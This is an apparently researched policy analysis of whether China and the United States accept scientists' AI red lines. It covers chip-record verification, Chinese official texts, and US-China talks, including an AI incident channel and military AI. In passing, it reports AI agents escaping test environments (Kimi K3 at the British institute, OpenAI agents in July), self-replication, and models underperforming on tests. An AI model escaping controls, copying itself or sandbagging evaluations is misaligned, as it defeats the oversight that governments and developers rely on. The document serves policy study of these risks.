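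The best-known scheme for chip records comes from Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would hand over an account of its training runs, and inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched the account. They would not have to examine every chip. If a secret run used a fraction f of a country's chips, and inspectors sampled n of them, then

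chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one chip in a hundred were involved, a sample of 300 would catch the run about 95 percent of the time. This assumes nobody has tampered with the records and the inspectors have a complete list of chips to sample from. Smuggling makes that list hard to compile, and Huawei's chips would need the same features as Nvidia's. There is also little trust to build on. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market, after American lawmakers proposed adding location tracking to exported chips.

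Chip records also wouldn't show whether most of the Beijing lines had been crossed. They could show that a training run was larger than a country had declared, but not whether the resulting model can design a pathogen. The size of a training run also becomes a poorer guide to a model's abilities as methods improve. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would, after two years, allow a model that would have needed eight times as many operations when the limit was set. AI-accelerated research would make this happen sooner.

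Shared tests would address the question more directly. Two governments could agree on a set of tasks, run each other's models on them in a sealed facility and release only the scores. But a low score could still result from poor testing or from a model performing below its ability, and each government might suspect the other of arranging this. Each would also want proof that the model tested was the one in use. A digital fingerprint of the model's files could show that two copies were identical, but it could not rule out a stronger model elsewhere. In biology the tests themselves are sensitive, because good questions about weapons reveal to the other side what a government's own experts consider important.

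Nobody has yet shown that methods for detecting a crossed red line work between rivals. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), propose six overlapping layers of checks, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers, so that a cheat who got past one layer would still have to get past the others. They are optimistic about the combination but acknowledge that engineers have yet to build many of the parts or test them properly against attack. A promise to report serious incidents would be easier to check, because a victim abroad would sometimes expose a failure to report. But neither government would learn from such reports how close the other's models were to a red line.

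## Does the Chinese government accept these lines?

Chinese leaders accept the principle behind the scientists' red lines, which is that people must always be able to control AI. Officials have also described several of the same dangers. But no official Chinese text seems to adopt any of the five Beijing lines, or to forbid developers from building or releasing a model because of what it can do. Foreign observers disagree about how seriously to take the official warnings, partly because they often quote a president's speech, a voluntary standard and a magazine essay as if they all represented China's position equally.

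### Which Chinese texts carry authority

Laws and regulations come first, because regulators can punish companies for breaking them. A speech by Xi Jinping doesn't legally bind companies, but ministries have to turn it into policy, so it is often a good guide to future rules. A ministry's plan commits it to work on something, but not necessarily to finish it. Technical standards are mostly voluntary officially, though regulators may use them to decide whether to approve a product. Party journals explain the leadership's thinking to officials and sometimes prepare them for a change, but they also publish opinions that never become policy. State-backed institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory come last.

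| Source | Nearest thing to a red line | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Law: rules on generative AI, 2023 | Bans on illegal content | Yes, if they serve the public in China |
| Leader's speech: Xi Jinping, July 2026 | AI must be "always under human control" | No |
| Diplomatic text: Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | "a widely recognized safety governance framework" | No |
| Diplomatic text: chair's statement, World AI Conference, July 2026 | AI agents must have "behavioral boundaries" | No |
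| Ministry guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Users keep the final say over an agent's decisions | Partly; guidelines are weaker than regulations |
| Ministry plan: planning agency, November 2026 | None; a promise of faster legislation | Not yet |
| Technical framework: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | "trusted application, preventing loss of control" | No |
| Party journal: *Qiushi*, November 2026 | "Safety red lines" that nobody may cross | No |
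| State-backed institute: Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2026 | Red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control | No |

The laboratory's wording on extreme risk is the most specific of these sources, though it has the least authority. It can be precise because nobody has to follow what it writes.

### What the law requires now

China has no single national law on AI, as Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) points out, but it has binding rules on particular uses. Most of them concern what AI produces for the public. Under the 2023 rules, a company that offers a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out how to test the chatbot. The tests include at least 500 questions that it should refuse, such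 as requests for material that incites subversion, and the chatbot should refuse at least 95 percent of them. The standard has no equivalent test of whether a model can design a pathogen or copy itself.

Suppose a company in Beijing finds just before launch that its chatbot refuses only 90 percent of the forbidden questions and can copy itself to another server without permission. Regulators would not let the company launch until it fixed the refusals. The copying would cross the Beijing scientists' red line, but no Chinese rule clearly makes it a reason to hold the model back. If the company used the model only internally, the 2023 rules would not apply.

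An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, directs the state to improve AI risk monitoring and safety supervision. This gives officials a mandate but doesn't set red lines for developers.

This could change. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised to speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation. The agency also plans safety standards covering development through deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). Unlike the chatbot rules, standards that apply during development could cover a dangerous model before anyone outside the company used it. However, the announcement included no timetable, and Wang named no capability that the law would prohibit. The government had also planned to submit a draft AI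 law to the legislature in 2023 and again in 2024, then dropped it from its 2025 plan.

### Official warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials wrote about loss of control well before 2026. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee published in September 2024 under the guidance of the internet regulator, included a scenario in which future AI obtains outside resources, replicates itself and seeks power. The framework stated only that this could not be ruled out. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how version 2.0 added a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence to the scenario a year later. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then explained that the new principle on loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Reuters still treated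 version 2.0 as current in September 2026.

Self-replication and power-seeking are two of the five Beijing red lines, so the regulator's experts and the scientists evidently have similar concerns. But the scientists had wanted both banned, while the framework lists them as hazards without prohibiting them.

The guidelines on AI agents that the regulator and other agencies issued in May 2026 come closer to imposing a duty on developers. Developers are supposed to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside more ordinary problems such as poisoned data. However, they deal with managing agents that misbehave, so a developer whose agent could replicate itself would comply if it could catch the agent doing so.

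When Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called on countries to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI. He also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang had warned at Davos in January 2025 about "reckless competition among countries" rather than about AI systems escaping human control.

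The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, which the Chinese government published for other countries to join, is less specific. It proposes risk assessments, tiered management and the widely recognised framework quoted in the table. Such a framework could one day contain red lines, but the plan does not propose any.

The chair's statement from the 2026 conference has fifteen points (Jiemian, *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2026). Human control comes in the seventh, after innovation, open source, data, energy and jobs. The eighth is about frontier models, which the chair considers a potential threat to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. The chair asks the world's leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence" and fit their models with "necessary guardrails". The tenth point calls for global crisis management against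 terrorists and organised criminals who misuse AI. That is close to what the IDAIS scientists had asked for in London three months earlier, although the chair mentions neither self-replication nor biological weapons, and the latter made up half of the London text.

A chair's statement also commits attendees to less than a joint declaration would. The host issues it, so the officials who attended, from more than a hundred countries and organisations, did not have to sign it. China could therefore write what it liked about limits on frontier models, and it chose to write about guardrails and prudence.

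### The *Qiushi* essay

The most alarming official language so far appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal. Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect, which could threaten human survival. The journal gives no affiliation for Qing Yuan, which may be a pen name.

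The passage says that a danger the 2024 framework could not rule out has now begun. *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage eleven days later in a shorter article, so the journal evidently did not regard it as a slip. However, the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" is a little ambiguous. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a blogger's survey of Chinese reactions, some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

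Qing Yuan also uses the phrase "red lines", arguing that governments should leave reasonable room for industry to experiment, make full use of AI in the economy and "draw safety red lines that cannot be crossed", but does not list what those lines should forbid. Chinese governments can write more exact red lines. The best-known example requires the country to keep at least 1.8 billion mu of farmland, or about 120 million hectares, which anyone with a reliable map can check.

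The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the phrase translated as "safety red lines" could equally be translated as "security red lines". An engineer in San Francisco who read about a safety red line would think of a model that escapes or helps to make a virus, while a Chinese official could also think of a model that spreads political rumours.

Much of the essay conflicts with the scientists' programme. Qing Yuan advises governments to let each country regulate AI in its own way rather than impose a single model, whereas the Beijing scientists wanted an international audit of every country's rules. Qing Yuan also advises governments to give up "black-or-white" thinking about AI, but a red line is about as black-and-white as a rule can be. The essay acknowledges that countries disagree about where to draw ethical red lines on autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use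 of data, and attributes this partly to differences between Western individualism and developing countries' concern for the public interest.

Qing Yuan's essay says that AI might threaten human survival. For the near future, though, Qing Yuan recommends cooperation on subjects that are not sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief, to build trust before trying anything harder. Public health monitoring might help detect an outbreak from an engineered virus, but otherwise these subjects have little to do with frontier models.

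### Two new organisations

The China AI Safety and Development Association, set up in the first half of 2025, is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and elsewhere. It is a network of existing universities and institutes, and it mainly represents China in discussions with foreign experts. MIRI lists Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi among the association's leaders, and all three have signed IDAIS red lines. Yao warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Although these leaders support red lines, the association is not a regulator and has no known power to set one, test a company's model against it or stop a release.

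The World AI Cooperation Organization is an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Countries signed the agreement to create it during the July 2026 conference. According to the chair's statement, its purpose is to narrow the AI gap between rich and poor countries by helping the Global South develop, use and govern the technology. The statement gives it no task related to dangerous capabilities, and one of its principles is respect for national sovereignty, which would make inspections harder to justify.

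The organisation could still take on such a task, since it is open to all countries and governing AI is part of its brief. But the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the Global Call's organisers would like to copy, is not encouraging. Governments founded that agency in 1957 both to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted its help to weapons. The Shanghai organisation has only a version of the first job.

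### Is Beijing moving towards the scientists?

The case that the Chinese government is moving toward accepting these lines rests on how official statements have changed. Loss of control first appeared as a cautious scenario in a technical document. Within two years, Xi himself had spoken about it, and the Party's theory journal had then called it a present danger. In January 2026 the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, had also published *Why the World Is Paying Attention to Super AI* (2026), a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, which gave a signatory of the Beijing red lines a very large audience.

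jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the *Qiushi* passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. His opinion carries some weight because he had been cautious about this only two months earlier. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), he argued that Americans fit every AI incident into a story about machines that outthink people, while China's leaders consider new evidence "without the conclusion in mind". If that is right, the escapes and break-ins of summer 2026 could have affected Beijing more than years of argument had.

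Sceptics answer that the essay may express only the journal's own view, and that it doesn't call for anyone to slow down. They can also point to *What We Need More as AI Grows Stronger* (Yang Jianlei, 2026), which a sister journal, *Hongqi Wengao*, published in June. It described AI as a tool of production with no consciousness of its own, and treated panic about machines replacing humans as a misconception that could lead to strategic mistakes. But the editors had invited several scholars to contribute different views, so Yang wasn't announcing a policy either. Neither article proves whether the Party takes the danger seriously. Qing Yuan's essay has the better claim to authority, since *Qiushi* is the senior journal and parts of the essay repeat Xi's July speech almost word for word. But the chair's statement that Xi's government issued at the conference where he spoke contains nothing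 like the essay's sentence about human survival.

#### Diplomacy and export controls

A more damaging suspicion is that Beijing talks about AI safety because doing so serves its interests. Analysts at Tsinghua CISS, a security think tank in Beijing, observe that each power describes AI risk in a way that suits its own position. The United States stresses existential risk from frontier models, which makes its own companies indispensable, while China calls AI safety "a global public good", which challenges Western leadership. The IDAIS scientists had used nearly the same phrase as the title of their Venice statement, so it can serve China's diplomacy and still express the scientists' concerns.

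The two purposes combine in the *Qiushi* essay. Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries", which can only mean the United States and perhaps its allies, of repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. The essay claims this has destroyed the trust needed for work on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. An American official could easily read this as an offer to discuss safety once Washington sells China more chips. The essay also appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, when Beijing had strong reason to look responsible.

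People who take the warnings seriously reasonably point to the audience. *Qiushi* is a Chinese-language journal for Party officials, and a government that wanted only to impress foreigners would not need to tell its own officials that AI might threaten human survival. The 2024 framework came out when hardly anyone in Washington was reading such documents. Self-interest does not rule out sincerity either, since Beijing could expect safety rules to burden its rivals more and still fear the dangers of AI. The sceptics' evidence shows that Beijing benefits from safety language, but it doesn't show that the warnings are insincere.

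#### Open-weight models

Chinese companies continue to publish their best models for anyone to download. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 among those whose full weights were public by September. GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of reasoning about software flaws, the ability behind the Beijing line on cyberattacks. In August, Kimi K3 got round the controls of a test environment run by the British government's AI Security Institute, and by September anyone with enough computers could run it. If the Chinese government saw an escaped model as a threat to human survival, it would presumably have questioned Moonshot, but it has not announced any restriction on the model.

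Many Chinese developers regard openness as a safeguard. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who wants the best AI to be open and cheap because he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI with it. Officials can add that security teams can inspect and adapt an open model, as Hugging Face did when it used one to investigate July's break-in. This argument is serious for cyberattacks, where defenders also benefit from good tools, but much weaker for biological weapons, since having the same model does not protect a hospital from a new virus.

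Chinese laboratories may also assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that they see themselves as fast followers who can "piggyback" on American work on alignment and security. That could work for methods that American companies publish, but it would not help with filters and monitoring, which a Chinese company gives up when it publishes a model's weights.

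Defenders of Beijing's record can point to Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as evidence that Chinese companies have some concern about the risk. The US government has not banned open-weight models either, and Meta released one in August. Even so, a Chinese red line on weapons or cyberattacks would burden Chinese companies more than American ones, and there is no sign yet that the Chinese government has decided to impose that burden.

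#### Social stability

China's binding rules put protecting the Party ahead of protecting humanity, if they protect humanity at all, and the security services appear to have the same priorities. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Chen named six main risks, one of them to the security of the political regime. The first was damage to social stability from deepfakes, influence campaigns and "cognitive warfare", and the second was cyber threats. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) points out that human extinction was not on the list. The same week, Chinese state media dismissed Anthropic's call to slow AI development as a Cold War tactic.

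China's work on standards has a similar emphasis. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reported that 49 of the 78 concern particular industries or uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing. When China's market regulator described a proposed international guideline on generative AI, it named two common risks, deepfakes and "poisoned" models.

But Chen's job as minister of state security is to protect the regime, so his list is poor evidence of what the science ministry or Xi thinks. Chen also wrote that American models such as Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, so at least one danger on his list overlaps with the scientists' red lines. The refusal to slow down is also less decisive than it looks, because the Beijing scientists did not ask countries to slow AI in general, though the burden of proof they put on developers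 would probably have done so.

The controls on content may eventually help the scientists' cause. Regulators already make companies test chatbots before launch, then check the results and reject some of the chatbots. They could add questions about pathogens to the same test fairly quickly, whereas a country without such a system would have to build one. They still need an instruction to do so and a rule that covers downloadable models and models used inside a company.

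The warnings about loss of control are probably sincere, at least among the officials and advisers who work on the subject. But there is little evidence that Beijing puts preventing loss of control ahead of growth, open models or political stability, and the government has not publicly had to choose between them. The promised AI law may force a choice, because its drafters will have to decide whether any capability is dangerous enough to stop a Chinese company from releasing a model that the rest of the industry wants to use.

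## What will Washington accept, and what has it agreed with Beijing?

The Chinese government has not yet said which AI capabilities would be dangerous enough to keep a model off the market. The American government has gone further in practice, since the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, but it refuses to let any international body make such decisions. Washington's agreements with Beijing cover only talks, a channel for reporting accidents, and the principle that humans should stay in charge of weapons.

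### The American objection to global rules

The American position hardened when Donald Trump returned to office. Under Joe Biden, the United States had signed the Seoul ministerial statement, accepting that governments might one day propose common risk thresholds. On his first day back, in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the White House asked officials to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that set AI rules and standards.

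At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly approved anyway. Trump told the General Assembly that September that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, as Roytburg reported. Later that week Kratsios wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

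There is a reasonable case for this position. American companies have the strongest models, and a limit that holds every country at the same level would remove that advantage. American breaches would probably also be exposed sooner than Chinese ones, because American journalists, courts and whistleblowers have more freedom. But these arguments are much stronger against a global licensing body than against a narrow ban. The United States would lose very little by promising that its companies will not sell AI that designs pathogens. It also accepted international control of a dangerous technology when it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors visit American chemical plants.

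At home, the Trump administration is more cautious about AI than its speeches suggest. In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch points out that Trump has rejected calls to slow frontier development and written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet his administration reviews models before their release under a "strident" scheme that is voluntary only in name. The AI Action Plan also called for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, and the IDAIS scientists made a similar recommendation in London a year later. American officials and the scientists therefore fear some of the same things, but they disagree about who should decide what to do.

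#### The biological weapons proposal

Trump has made one international proposal that sounds like a red line. In his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, he announced that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. Presumably software would search satellite images, shipping records, scientific papers and genetic data for signs of a secret weapons programme, and people would investigate whatever it found.

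This proposal would use AI to carry out inspections but would not require anyone to inspect AI models. If a company published a model that gave excellent advice on making a virus more contagious, the system could at best detect the laboratory of someone who had followed that advice. The Beijing scientists wanted to prevent such a model from existing.

The proposal is still interesting because the United States had long obstructed efforts to verify the Convention. In 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have sent inspectors to laboratories, arguing that they would miss cheats and expose American commercial secrets. Software that works from outside the laboratories might avoid exposing those secrets. It would be harder to make the software something "everyone can trust". Each government would be unlikely to accept an accusation based on the other's model if it could not examine that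 model. Beijing and Washington would have to agree on the model, its data and how to test it, which would require much of the technical cooperation that the scientists have been asking for.

#### "Exactly where it is"

On 24 September 2026, a few hours before he met Xi Jinping at the White House, Trump said in a post quoted by Roytburg that they would discuss "super intelligence", his new name for AI. He wanted to leave it "exactly where it is" and said China did too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Prosecution by the Department of Justice is a sensible way to enforce a limit on use, such as a ban on AI-assisted fraud. It would have done little about the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July, since nobody had intended what they did.

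Standing next to Trump later that day, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to ensure that the development of AI "is always under human control". That view is compatible with leaving the rules as they are, so the two leaders did not flatly contradict each other, but Xi did not endorse leaving the rules alone. The post also did not accurately reflect American policy, because Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed a new mechanism to the Chinese a few days earlier.

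### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Biden and Xi had agreed to hold the talks when they met in California the previous November. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one.

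Both sides called the meeting constructive. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, and that they wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Neither side announced any limits, and they held no second round while Biden was president.

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons in their readouts, in almost identical words, which makes it the best-documented limit on AI that the United States and China share.

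The promise made in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is the last step in a long process. Suppose an AI system analyses radar and satellite data and warns a president that missiles will land in ten minutes. The president still decides whether to launch, so the agreement holds, but he decides in a hurry and on evidence that only the machine has had time to examine. A software error could start a nuclear war without anyone breaking the promise.

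The promise also required little of either country, since neither is known to have planned to let a computer launch its missiles. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment publicly in 2022, and American officials had been asking China and Russia to match it. China had not done so until Lima, so the promise did change its public position. Nobody can verify the promise, because states guard their nuclear command systems more closely than almost anything else. The two governments made it anyway, which suggests that they will sometimes accept a limit without verification if they have no wish to cross it.

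### One dialogue with two names

Trump and Xi took up the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. The month before, Anthropic had released its Mythos model, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks had worried officials in both capitals. The two leaders agreed to new government talks on AI safety but announced few details, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They also discussed guardrails but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

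Some Americans support the talks for strategic reasons. Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in San Francisco that talking gives the United States "visibility into where China is going" with AI. She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument could persuade hawks in Congress, who would have no patience with appeals to the common good. But Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a good reason to withhold useful information.

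The talks that led to an agreement took place in New York in September, alongside trade negotiations. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. China's commerce ministry described them as the two countries' first dialogue on AI. The two had already held AI talks in Geneva, so the ministry presumably meant the first since the Beijing summit.

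Security officials led the American side in Geneva and diplomats led the Chinese side, but in New York both sides were led by the officials in charge of tariffs, Bessent and He. The two meet often and have the attention of their presidents, which is an advantage. But neither of them regulates AI companies or commands soldiers, and a negotiator who handles both safety and trade may be tempted to make concessions on one to gain something on the other. Roytburg reported that looser American controls on chips were among Xi's main requests that week.

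After the summit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the next exchange is due by November. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence". According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

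Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two results on the same day, but called them a dialogue on artificial intelligence and a channel for AI-related incidents. It mentioned no agreement about the name. The Chinese foreign ministry gave journalists a polite but noncommittal answer, saying that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

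This may only be tact towards Trump, who likes to choose names for things. But the difference could matter later, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" (SI) for AI that far exceeds human abilities, while Trump's government now uses it for all AI. If a mediocre model caused a blackout, an American official would call it an SI incident, and a Chinese official who wanted to avoid an embarrassing phone call could answer that nothing superintelligent was involved. A written agreement would do better to use the Chinese wording, which is broader and clearer.

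#### How the incident channel might work

Neither government has published rules for the channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

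If an American company's agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese electricity company, the Chinese engineers would see a skilled attack coming from American addresses, and their government would have to decide whether it was the start of something worse. Washington could quickly tell them that the attacker was a runaway model, which servers it was using and when the company expected to shut it down. The Chinese might not believe the message, particularly since a deliberate attacker could send the same one, but they would at least have something to check and a reason to wait before retaliating.

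The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar arrangement. They set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to tell each other at once about any accident that risked setting off a nuclear weapon. The AI version is harder because a government usually knows where its warheads are, but it learns about an escaped model only if the developer notices and reports it. Anthropic took seven months to find its January 2026 incident. Downloadable models are harder still. If somebody in Brazil ran Moonshot's Kimi K3 and it attacked a bank in Chicago, the Chinese government might know less about the attack than the bank.

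Past experience with Chinese hotlines is not encouraging either. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call. Both governments show some sign of wanting to do better. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says they also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to help good relations outlast the friendship between the two presidents.

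### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, before the leaders met again, Bessent described what the Americans wanted from the dialogue. He said he expected the two sides to compare how they evaluate advanced models before release, and confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", wording that seems close to Xi's own.

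Comparing tests would be useful even if neither side shared any results. If officials agreed on how to run a trial with biology students, they would at least be measuring the same thing, whereas Chinese and American developers often measure different things. Bessent did not suggest that the dialogue would go on to set a shared threshold.

Neither government seems to have announced a separate round of talks in November. The Korea Times had taken the White House's deadline to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said that meeting would advance the dialogue. The promised round may therefore have been the leaders' discussion of AI at that meeting.

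#### Where "minimum guardrails" comes from

Many headlines after the meeting on 19 November said that Trump and Xi had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to an interview Trump gave to NBC. He said that he and Xi both had a strong interest in superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance is a news aggregator whose article converts every sum into yen, so the quotations may have been translated into Japanese and back, and may differ slightly from Trump's exact words.

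The phrase does not appear in the Chinese readout. By Trump's account, he and Xi both felt that some guardrails would be good but did not discuss what they might be. This is still a change from September, when he wanted to leave AI exactly where it was and thought the Department of Justice was a sufficient guardrail. On the same day, however, he told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). He may see no conflict if he and Xi arrange the guardrails between themselves.

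#### What Bessent said about military decisions

Bessent gave a more specific account the next day on the American business channel CNBC. He listed the agreement among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He described the agreement in three ways that do not mean the same thing.

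- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

American and Chinese warships both carry automatic guns to defend against missiles. A missile may arrive within seconds of appearing on the radar, so the crew can switch the gun to a mode in which it finds and shoots at targets by itself. Each use of this mode would breach the first version, unless switching the gun on counts as involvement. The other two versions would allow it, because shooting down one missile is not a major operation. The third would also allow a swarm of drones to choose its own targets during an invasion, provided a general had ordered the invasion.

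"Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers an officer who has twenty seconds to approve each target on a list and approves them all. The sentence from Lima required human *control*, which is a stronger requirement, although nobody has defined that either. American policy before Shenzhen did not go as far as Bessent's first version. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows some weapons to select and attack targets without further approval.

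The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's opinion, not as something he and Trump agreed. Elsewhere, the readout does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

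| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions; favoured the UN as the main channel |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" dialogue; channel for "SI incidents"; agreement on the new name | Dialogue on artificial intelligence; channel for AI-related incidents |
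| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions (Bessent); "minimum guardrails" (Trump) | The two countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control |

The American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen may differ for innocent reasons. Chinese readouts mostly record what Xi said, so if Trump raised military AI and Xi agreed briefly, the drafters might have left it out. They might also have thought that "always under human control" covered weapons too. Or Bessent, who was on television to present the trip as a success, may have described a friendly exchange as an agreement. But China published the sentence about nuclear weapons in 2024, so its officials can record a joint commitment on military AI when they want to.

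Other evidence also calls for caution. In February 2026, at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, neither the United States nor China endorsed a non-binding declaration that included human responsibility for AI weapons. They may have changed their minds over the next nine months, or may prefer a private understanding to a text written with dozens of other countries. But governments that had really accepted Bessent's first version would probably tell their armed forces what it meant. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side had explained by 28 November how the agreement would work. No joint text seems to have appeared since.

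### How much of the scientists' list is covered?

The table sets the official record against the five red lines from the Beijing scientists and the two military examples from the Global Call.

| Limit | Who proposed it | Closest official result | Where it is written down |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying or self-improvement without human approval and assistance | Beijing scientists | An escaped model might count as an incident | The channel is in both September announcements; the limit is in neither |
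| No undue power-seeking | Beijing scientists | General remarks about human control | Chinese readouts |
| No substantial help with designing weapons of mass destruction | Beijing scientists | None; Trump's 2025 proposal concerns inspection and did not come from talks with China | Nowhere |
| No very costly cyberattacks by AI acting alone | Beijing scientists | Warnings about serious incidents | As for copying |
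| No consistent deception of designers or regulators | Beijing scientists | A plan to compare testing practices | Bessent's speech |
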